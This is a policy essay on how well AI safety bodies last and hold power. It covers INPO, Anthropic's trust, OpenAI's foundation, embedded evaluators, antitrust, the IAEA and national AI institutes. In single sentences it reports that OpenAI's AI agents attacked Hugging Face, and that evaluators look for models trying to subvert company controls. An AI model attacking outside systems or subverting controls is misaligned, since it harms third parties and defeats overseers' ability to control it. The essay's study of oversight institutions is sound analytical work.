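Many supporters of democracy object on principle to bodies that represent future generations. Nobody knows exactly what people in 2080 will want, and those people cannot dismiss an official who misrepresents them. A commissioner could therefore present personal opinions as the interests of future people. The resulting policies would burden people alive now, including poor people with urgent needs, who may have voted for something else.

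Defenders reply that present voters already make binding decisions for later ones. A government that lets a species die out or leaves dangerous waste behind takes choices away from people who had no vote. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that today's citizens should act as trustees of democracy, so that later citizens will have at least as much control over their own decisions as citizens have today. Protecting their ability to choose is a more modest aim than guessing what they will want.

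The reply works well for a duty to report and respond. Ministers who must explain why they rejected advice can still reject it, and voters learn more about the decision. Regular reporting takes up officials' time and may favour problems that already have a statutory body, but it leaves elected politicians in charge. A veto is much harder to defend, since one unelected person could use it to stop a policy that most voters want.

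A power to delay lies between the two. It can give legislators time to notice a harm they would otherwise miss, but near a deadline it can defeat a bill, as some Israeli politicians feared. Legislators could limit that danger by fixing the length of the delay in advance and letting a majority vote to end it early.

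## Can companies sustain safety bodies of their own?

A company can set up a safety body in weeks, without waiting for a legislature, and can give it access that outside inspectors would struggle to get. But the company can also close that body as soon as it becomes inconvenient. America's nuclear utilities have nevertheless run their own inspectorate for 47 years, which makes it the strongest precedent for self-regulation in AI.

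### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within nine months of the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years it sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes experienced operators on loan from other utilities, who watch the staff at work and list the plant's weaknesses. INPO then gives the plant a grade from 1 (best) to 5. It has no legal power to fine a company or close a reactor.

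INPO relies instead on executives' embarrassment in front of their peers. The public never sees the grades, but the utilities' chief executives see one another's at a private meeting. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that they had to attend. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told the outlet that he was always clear about what was going on at his company's two nuclear units, but less clear about two of its coal units.

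A poor grade also costs money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's findings when it sets premiums. Devanney, a harsh critic of the government regulator, the NRC, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains why the utilities put up with this. Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public and the government against every reactor in the country, so each company's future depended on the least careful operator. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* gives the same reason for the industry's support of INPO. Devanney adds a financial reason, which is that the utilities insure one another under the Price-Anderson Act. All reactor owners have to contribute if an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers.

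Rees also shows how much INPO depended on the regulator, the NRC. For years INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, but the owner did little. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the company's board, and the company's two top executives soon left. Peer pressure worked only after the NRC had shown what could happen to a company that ignored INPO.

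American reactors have improved greatly since INPO began. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and less than one a year by the late 1990s. Over the same period, reactors' output rose from under 60% of the maximum to nearly 90%. In ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's own representative gives the utilities' staff most of the credit.

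Nobody can say how much of the rest is due to INPO. Every American nuclear utility joined, which leaves no outsiders for comparison, and the NRC was tightening its inspections at the same time. The owners also had growing commercial reasons to keep their plants running. The economist Catherine Hausman found that safety did not get worse, and by some measures improved, at plants that passed from regulated utilities to companies selling power in competitive markets.

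INPO has also missed a problem that developed slowly. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a valve had stuck open before the Three Mile Island accident, found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining held back the coolant. The corrosion had grown for years while both INPO and the NRC inspected the plant.

Critics object most to INPO's secrecy. INPO argues, plausibly, that operators will admit mistakes only in private. But people who live near a plant cannot find out its grade or judge whether INPO is strict. Campaigners asked the NRC for some of INPO's reports under freedom of information law, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the agency withhold them. NRC staff can read INPO's evaluations, however, so someone outside the industry can check them against government inspectors' findings.

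Other industries have found INPO hard to copy. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission recommended a similar body for offshore drilling, separate from the industry's lobby group, the American Petroleum Institute. But the companies set up their Center for Offshore Safety inside the lobby group.

### Anthropic's trust

AI companies have mostly tried to regulate themselves individually. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns but does not oblige anyone to hold them to that purpose. In 2023 Anthropic therefore announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five trustees with no financial stake in the company.

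The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number it can elect was to grow in stages, reaching a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic must also give the Trust notice of certain major changes. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, although Anthropic's board chose the first five.

These powers are indirect. The Trust can choose directors who take catastrophic risks seriously, but the directors decide whether to release a model, and the trustees learn of a problem only if someone tells them. The trustees' one-year terms also make it hard to build up experience. Two of the first five trustees left within a year, both to avoid conflicts of interest with their other work.

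Most changes to the Trust need the trustees' agreement, but its most important weakness is that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without them. Anthropic allowed this deliberately, because it wanted a way to correct mistakes in what it called an experiment. The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power, so the arrangement becomes harder to undo as more depends on it. That is a sensible way to combine flexibility with durability, but the 2023 announcement does not give the percentages, and without them nobody can tell how strong the protection is.

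Anthropic went public in November 2026, in what the Associated Press called the largest such offering on record (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The effect on the Trust depends on who holds the votes, because a supermajority is very hard to assemble from thousands of scattered shareholders but much easier if a few people or funds hold most of the voting power. Directors can also now see every day what caution costs in share price, but they have no comparable measure of the harm it prevents.

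### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later added a commercial subsidiary. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and dismiss all of the company's directors.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, negotiated conditions before they let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead. A safety and security committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model, and its chair may not be a director of the company. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests.

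On paper, this arrangement is stronger than Anthropic's trust, because the Foundation controls the whole board, its committee can stop a release directly, and state officials outside the company have an interest in enforcing the terms. But when the restructuring took effect, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board and were therefore supervising themselves.

OpenAI's history also shows that legal control may give a board little real power. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal right to do this, but almost all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and within five days Altman was back. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. They had explained their decision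 badly, and a better-prepared board might have won. Still, a body that can dismiss a chief executive must have the support of people the company needs, such as its researchers. At OpenAI those people held shares whose value depended on the company's success.

### Safety teams and safety policies

Safety teams inside a company have even less protection. In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. The team lasted ten months. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and one, Jan Leike, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it would spread the work across its research groups.

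In October 2024 OpenAI closed a team that advised on how ready the company and the world were for AGI, after its leader, Miles Brundage, left to work more independently. In February 2026 it disbanded another small team, which had spent less than a year and a half explaining the company's mission to staff and the public. OpenAI described that change as routine reorganisation.

Closing a unit does not always end its work, as with the government agencies in Lewis's data. OpenAI still employs many safety researchers, and people who sit with product teams may have more influence than a separate group that others ignore. But a separate team has a budget that outsiders can ask about and a leader whose resignation makes news. Once a company has dispersed the team, a gradual cut in safety work is much harder for outsiders to see.

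Companies have also rewritten their safety policies, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. It also stopped tracking persuasion under the policy and left it to other rules, such as its limits on political campaigning. This matters for slow-moving risks because AI that gradually shifts people's beliefs is more likely to cause such harm than most of the dangers that stayed on the list.

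Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause even if other developers did not. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It promised instead to publish regular risk reports, some with outside review. Chris Painter of METR, the nonprofit that measures AI time horizons, warned that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up without any single moment setting off an alarm.

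Both revisions loosened a promise just as it was becoming harder to keep. The companies' reasons have some merit, since a unilateral pause might achieve little and a policy written in 2023 was bound to need changes. But each company decided whether to release itself from its own promise, whereas INPO's members could not rewrite their grades. Such policies therefore have little credibility as commitments, whatever their authors' intentions.

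### Evaluators with inside access

In September 2026, after reports that OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that month, explains that this access matters because many risks depend on how a company uses its models internally. Until then, evaluators had mostly tested models from outside the company, before release. GovAI recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising concerns.

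Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customers' data and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

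METR had fewer rights in its earlier work for the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked their review altogether. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even an unused veto can influence a report, because the writers know about it.

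The first serious test came in November, with METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, much more than the narrow categories it had described three weeks earlier. METR could publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on evidence that Anthropic had removed. Anthropic said it had removed so much of this evidence because it could help other developers move faster.

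Liam Byrne, who chairs the British parliament's business committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing. Keeping such details from rivals may well be good for safety, but the committee is not a rival, and the NRC, which also handles trade secrets, can read what INPO writes.

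OpenAI's terms are tighter. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in November. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff whom Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but may not publish results about it. The published results will therefore leave out the systems for which inside access is most useful, since outsiders can already test released models.

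Outside evaluators can also face limits on publishing what staff tell them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will look for signs that models try to subvert OpenAI's controls. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that the team cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

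In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen access over time. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

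OpenAI can also end these arrangements by letting them expire. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 but have not settled the details. The Second Bank of the United States lost its national role when its charter expired, and here the company under examination decides whether to renew. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which removes one source of pressure, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to be tactful.

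The most useful term in these agreements is the right to disclose what the evaluators could not see or publish. If readers know that OpenAI refused a request, they can draw conclusions from that. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that committee uses its power to halt a release, the Foundation will have independent evidence to show employees and the public, which it lacked in 2023.

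### The antitrust suit

AI companies that tried to build a joint body like INPO would run into competition law. On 18 September 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), the subscribers argue that the companies' leaders in effect agreed to restrict competition when they publicly supported slowing AI development.

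American law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a company that loses such a case pays three times the damage. Plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, because rivals who separately reach the same opinion break no law. Courts usually weigh the benefits of joint standards against the harm to competition, so shared inspections or a common record of incidents would probably be allowed. A joint slowdown looks like an agreement to produce less, and courts are much stricter about those.

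A safety motive is not a general defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, since company lawyers may advise against meetings at which rivals discuss when to hold back a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption for safety could also protect agreements to keep prices high or exclude new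 competitors. A law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid this problem, and according to White's letter, Amodei has now proposed one that includes a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

### How far INPO's conditions hold for AI

The utilities supported INPO because an accident at one company threatened them all. Whether AI developers are in the same position depends on how customers and governments would react to an accident. To use invented figures, suppose there are five developers, each with a 5% chance of a serious accident every year. If an accident at one developer costs each of the others $20 billion in lost business and new restrictions, each developer can expect to lose an average of $4 billion a year from its rivals' accidents. Inspections that halved the risk would save each developer $2 billion a year, far more than the inspections would cost.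 But if customers switched to the developers that had not had an accident, and this was worth $5 billion to each of them, the same inspections would reduce each developer's expected gains by $500 million a year.

The events of September 2026 fit either version. Anthropic may have opened itself to inspection because its rival's accident had damaged trust in the whole industry, or because it wanted to look like the safer choice. Either motive can produce good inspections for a while, but a company has a reason to care whether its rivals are inspected too only if their accidents would also hurt it.

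In 1979 most utilities were local monopolies, so one company's engineers could inspect another's plant without learning anything that would help their own employer win its customers. AI companies are rivals, and Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report to keep it from other developers. It is therefore hard to imagine AI companies lending inspectors to examine each other, and a joint body would have to employ its own or use nonprofits such as METR. INPO survived when competition came to electricity markets in the 1990s, but by then it had nearly twenty years of practice and a reputation to protect.

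The AI industry also lacks the kind of insurer and regulator that made nuclear operators take INPO's opinion seriously. No mutual insurer makes AI developers pay for one another's accidents or charges them more after a bad inspection, and no American agency can close an AI company's data centre as the NRC closed Peach Bottom. Legislators could fill both gaps by making developers share liability for large accidents and by giving a public body the right to read evaluators' full reports. Self-regulation would then depend less on each company's willingness to cooperate.

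Neither change would do much about slow risks. The utilities feared an accident that everybody would see and blame on nuclear power. If, over twenty years, doctors lose their skills or people come to depend on AI companions, no single developer will have caused it, and each can expect to keep its customers. Companies hold much of the data that would reveal such a trend, but they have little to gain from looking for it.

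## Would an international AI body outlast rivalry among its members?

Countries can generally enforce their laws only within their own borders, and the leading AI developers are in two rival countries, the United States and China. Several governments and researchers therefore want an international body to set AI standards or inspect AI developers. Its members would be competing over the technology it oversaw, and any of them could stop funding it, turn inspectors away or leave.

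### How international organisations end

Many international organisations end, although they have a reputation for lasting forever, as government agencies do. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ended, at an average age of 23. Of those 218, 22% ended within ten years of their founding. The average leaves out organisations that still exist, so the expected lifespan of a new one is longer than 23 years.

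Governments replaced 61 of the 218 with a successor and merged 40 into other organisations, so in almost half the cases some of the work probably continued. They dissolved another 58 and let 48 fade away. Only four expired on a date set in their founding treaty.

Estimates of the death rate of international organisations differ mainly because researchers treat replacements and mergers differently. Of the 534 organisations in a widely used dataset, *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) counts 200 as terminated. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) counts 140, leaving out those that carried on under another name or inside another body.

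The type of work an organisation does affects its chances of survival. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's estimates imply that, other things being equal, technical and scientific organisations had slightly less than half the risk of ending without a successor that economic organisations had. The risk for security organisations was about 80% higher than for economic ones, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when she also counted replacements and mergers as deaths.

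The First World War shows the same pattern on a small scale. Of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914, 16 did not survive the war and its aftermath. Both security bodies ended, but 17 of the 19 technical ones survived, including the International Telecommunication Union and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures. Governments needed these technical bodies' services and had little reason to fight over them.

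An AI body could belong to either group. If it agreed on ways to measure AI's effects, it would resemble the Bureau of Weights and Measures. If it checked whether rival powers were keeping to limits on AI, it would function as a security organisation.

### Large staffs and divided members

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, studied why some organisations survive, using a sample of 150. The clearest predictor of survival was a secretariat with more than 50 permanent staff. Their estimate implies that organisations with one had about a ninth of the yearly risk of death of those without, although the range within one standard error is from a twentieth to a quarter. Wars between members and falling national incomes made no clear difference.

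Clauses that let members amend the treaty or withdraw made no difference either. This surprised Debre and Dijkstra, because negotiators include such clauses to help an organisation cope with shocks. But about three-quarters of organisations have them, which leaves few without them for comparison. Flexibility can also help a treaty do its job, as the Montreal Protocol's adjustments did, even if it doesn't prolong the treaty's life.

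Staff can plausibly save an organisation. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency lobbied other governments to pay more and kept working. But powerful states may also give large staffs to the organisations they already want to keep. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this problem without claiming to have solved it. The same problem affects Lewis's evidence on insulated American agencies.

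Their data may also exaggerate the effect. They had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the missing numbers were for organisations that had failed. When a number was missing, they classified the organisation as small unless other records suggested a large staff.

Members that voted less alike in the UN General Assembly, a measure of rivalry, were more likely to replace their organisation but no more likely to let it end without a successor. This finding is tentative because the sample contains only 16 replacements. Replacement can interrupt a data series, but it can also be an improvement. The World Trade Organization, for example, has stronger powers than the agreement it replaced.

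Severe upheavals are more dangerous. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 29% of existing organisations ended in the 1940s, compared with 5% in the 1980s. In Debre and Dijkstra's sample, only four organisations with large staffs ended, three of them after such upheavals. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, promoted the use of computers and is the closest precedent for an AI body. It closed because its field was changing rapidly and UNESCO was competing with it.

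### Zombie organisations

An organisation can also survive without doing much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied international economic organisations since 1950 and classified about 52% as alive and working, 10% as dead and 38% as "zombies", which still exist but make little or no progress towards their goals. Those that stayed active tended to have secretariats that could attract talented staff and act on their own initiative.

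It can be hard to tell which organisations are zombies. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni says the Arab Maghreb Union stopped meeting in 1994 and revived in 2012. Dijkstra and Debre count it as dead because, by their account, it has not met since 2007.

Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and output with its own past. If members keep meeting but produce less, the organisation is stagnating. A stagnating organisation can still be worth keeping. The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, founded in 1948 to coordinate American aid, kept meeting after the aid ended, and in 1961 its members turned it into the OECD. Gray also warns that a busy organisation may achieve little. An AI body could hold a summit and publish a report every year without changing what any company does.

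### What happens when members leave

Most international organisations survive the loss of a member. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied 532 of them and found that withdrawals did not, on average, raise the risk of death, even when several states left at once (*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, 2024). About 40% of the states that left later rejoined.

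The exit of a founding member was more dangerous, with the organization about five times as likely as usual to die in the following year. But the study includes only 74 such exits, and deaths are rare, so the estimate probably depends on two or three cases.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also found that organisations were more likely to survive after an economically powerful member left, and suggest that the remaining members may unite or introduce reforms. The evidence for higher survival is weaker than it looks. The size of the estimate suggests that no organisation died in the year after any of the roughly 100 such exits. But only 0.7% of organisations die in an ordinary year, so even if these exits made no difference, there would be about an even chance of seeing no deaths after 100 of them.

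The United States announced in January 2026 that it would leave 66 international organisations and UN bodies. Past cases of a country leaving one organisation are a poor guide to what happens when the largest contributor leaves dozens at once.

### Nuclear inspectors in Iraq and Iran

People who want an international AI inspectorate usually take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. Founded in 1957, it has its own treaty, about 2,500 staff and a budget to which members must contribute. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, as Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Since 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty has required its members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections.

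Until 1991, inspectors mainly checked the nuclear material that governments had declared. Iraq passed these checks while secretly working on a bomb, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers there.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. It gives inspectors more information and lets them visit undeclared sites at short notice and take environmental samples. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but any country can refuse to sign. The IAEA improved after a failure, as nuclear regulators in the United States and Japan did.

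Better inspections do not guarantee that governments will act on the findings. In early 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. It was right, but the United States and its allies invaded anyway.

The IAEA also cannot force its way into a site. If a country breaks its agreement, the board can report it to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

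Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation, and the inspectors left in July. They later returned to some sites but not to the bombed ones. By November the agency could no longer verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026.

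The IAEA kept its staff, budget and legal powers throughout, so it would not appear as a failure in survival statistics. It also usefully told other governments exactly what it could no longer verify. But Iranian officials accused it of giving the attackers a pretext. Whether or not that was fair, a government that expects inspections to help an enemy choose targets has a strong reason to keep inspectors out. Governments could have the same fear about inspections of their largest data centres.

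The IAEA mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, while most proposed AI inspectorates would oversee the leading developers and so would have to inspect the rival powers themselves. The five recognised nuclear powers accept IAEA inspections only at civilian sites they have offered. The United States and the Soviet Union supported the agency during the Cold War because both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

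### New START, a treaty with an end date

The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces under separate treaties. The last of these, New START, took effect in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. It was to last ten years and could be extended once, by up to five years. The two governments agreed to extend it in 2021.

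Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023, during its war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. When New START expired on 5 February 2026, Russia and the United States had no new treaty to replace it.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that only four organisations expired, but few founding treaties contain an end date, so her finding doesn't show that end dates are harmless. New START is not in her data because it had two members and no secretariat. When relations broke down, there was no independent staff whose job was to keep inspections going or argue for a new treaty.

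Removing the end date might not have saved it. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles had no end date, but the United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Still, an end date makes failure easier, as it did for the Second Bank of the United States. If an AI agreement is supposed to restrain the United States and China, the failure of these two treaties is more relevant than the IAEA's long life.

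### Belfield's plan

Belfield proposes four institutions that build on one another. Countries would first regulate AI training that uses more than a set amount of computing power, initially 10²⁶ operations. An International AI Agency would then develop common standards, check that countries and companies follow them and eventually inspect data centres. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulations. Finally, the United States, its allies and private companies could train the largest models in a joint project.

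Countries would take part mainly to get access to AI chips. Belfield notes that each type of nuclear equipment under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many of the steps in making AI chips are each carried out by only one to three companies. A few governments could therefore deny chips to a country that refused to join. The Montreal Protocol gave countries a similar reason to join by restricting trade with those that stayed out.

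This incentive would work on China only as long as China needed imported chips, and a joint project among America's allies would give China another reason to make its own. Belfield also accepts that his plans would be much less compelling if developers could train the best models without enormous data centres.

He answers three objections to copying the IAEA. The first is that governments do not agree about AI's dangers, and he replies that the leading powers already see a possible threat to national security and that testing will provide more evidence. The second is that software is intangible, and he replies that data centres are physical. The third is that the IAEA has failed, which he rejects. The second reply is the strongest for large training runs, but it does little to address slow-moving risks, which come mostly from how people use AI after training.

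The agency would also promote AI and share its benefits, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology, which could persuade poorer countries to join. But Congress split the US Atomic Energy Commission because promotion had interfered with safety, and an AI agency with both jobs might hesitate to report that a popular use of AI was harmful.

### What the existing AI bodies depend on

The table compares Belfield's proposed agency with three existing bodies and Britain's latest proposal. The last column is a judgement based on the record of other organisations.

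| Body | Secretariat | Money | Legal basis | Likely future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Agency (proposed) | Its own, if it copied the IAEA | Members' contributions, if it copied the IAEA | A treaty | Hard to found, but likely to last if it gained a large staff |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | UN staff | Existing UN resources | A General Assembly resolution | Could last as long as most members want it, but with few resources |
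| International AI Safety Report | Staff from Britain and other partners | Mainly the British government | An agreement at a summit | Could end or merge if its host lost interest |
| Network of AI safety institutes | A coordinating member | Members' own budgets | A joint statement | Could fade away without a decision to close it |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | None yet | None yet | None yet | Could be forgotten after Britain's G20 presidency |

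The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms and report every year on AI's effects. Governments discuss AI at a separate annual dialogue. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel can continue without American support, but it will struggle to study the leading companies if they and their government don't cooperate.

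The panel is not a separate organisation with its own treaty, so Eilstrup-Sangiovanni would not include it in her data. She cites an earlier study that found that bodies created by existing organisations died significantly more often between 1981 and 1992 than those founded directly by states.

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads, started at Britain's AI summit in 2023. Belfield expected the UN to take over some of this work, which would then have a broader membership. A merger would not be a failure if the same experts kept asking the same questions. Until then, the report's group and the UN's may compete for experts, money and attention, as the informatics bureau did with UNESCO.

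The network connects national AI safety institutes and the EU's AI Office, which share methods and run joint tests. It has no money of its own and depends on its members' budgets. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The change could mean that the network is losing its purpose, or that it is moving towards technical work, where international organisations last longest. Its joint tests will be better evidence of which is happening than its name. If the United States left, the network would lose a founding member, the kind of exit that did the most harm in von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's data.

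The AI summits have no permanent staff. Each host government provides the secretariat for its own summit. Belfield recommends a permanent secretariat that could check whether companies had kept their promises from the previous meeting.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree on the core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants an agreement, the Manchester Compact, during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). It would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

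The G20 is poorly suited to host such an agreement. It has no treaty or permanent secretariat, and its presidency passes to another country each year, so the next president could drop the subject.

In September 2026, all the G20's members, including China and Russia, backed an American framework for light regulation of AI, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that the framework favours existing regulators over new AI watchdogs. The G20 (2026) describes its objectives for AI as voluntary. The accord shows that rivals can sign the same document on AI when it requires little of them, but independent checks on their leading companies would require much more.

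Smaller groups could agree sooner. But Alden and Chan, in *Towards a Johannesburg declaration on AI governance*, describe the criticism that exclusive clubs such as the G7 encourage rival blocs and parallel organisations. China has already proposed a global AI body of its own. Two competing bodies could each survive for decades without access to the other side's developers.

Britain is also putting international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law at home (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)), so it could have neither if the talks fail. A fallback would be to ask an existing technical organisation to collect the incident reports. The International Telecommunication Union has survived two world wars, and the United States, China and Russia all belong to it. It could not make them report honestly, but it would have permanent staff to keep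 the records after the G20 moved on.

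## How secure are today's government AI safety bodies?

The network of AI safety institutes depends on its members' budgets, so it can last only if the national bodies do. The most important of these are in the United States, Britain and the European Union. All three started in 2023 or 2024, so survival statistics are of little use in judging them yet. But we can compare their legal basis, funding, staff, who appoints their leaders, and which allies would defend them against a hostile government.

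### The US centre

President Joe Biden's administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 without a law from Congress. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* describes members of both parties trying to make the institute permanent in the last weeks of 2024, because Donald Trump had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. One option was to do this through the yearly defence bill, but Axios (2024) reported that the congressional leaders' deal on AI failed.

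Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office but kept the institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Officials said the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Its work changed less, and that autumn the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", to mark what the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls "The Era of Super Intelligence". By October the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

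The centre lost much of its independence in 2026, though it would still count as surviving in Lewis's data, where a change of name doesn't end an agency. In April the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the administration's dislike of Anthropic was part of the reason. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Burns's successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

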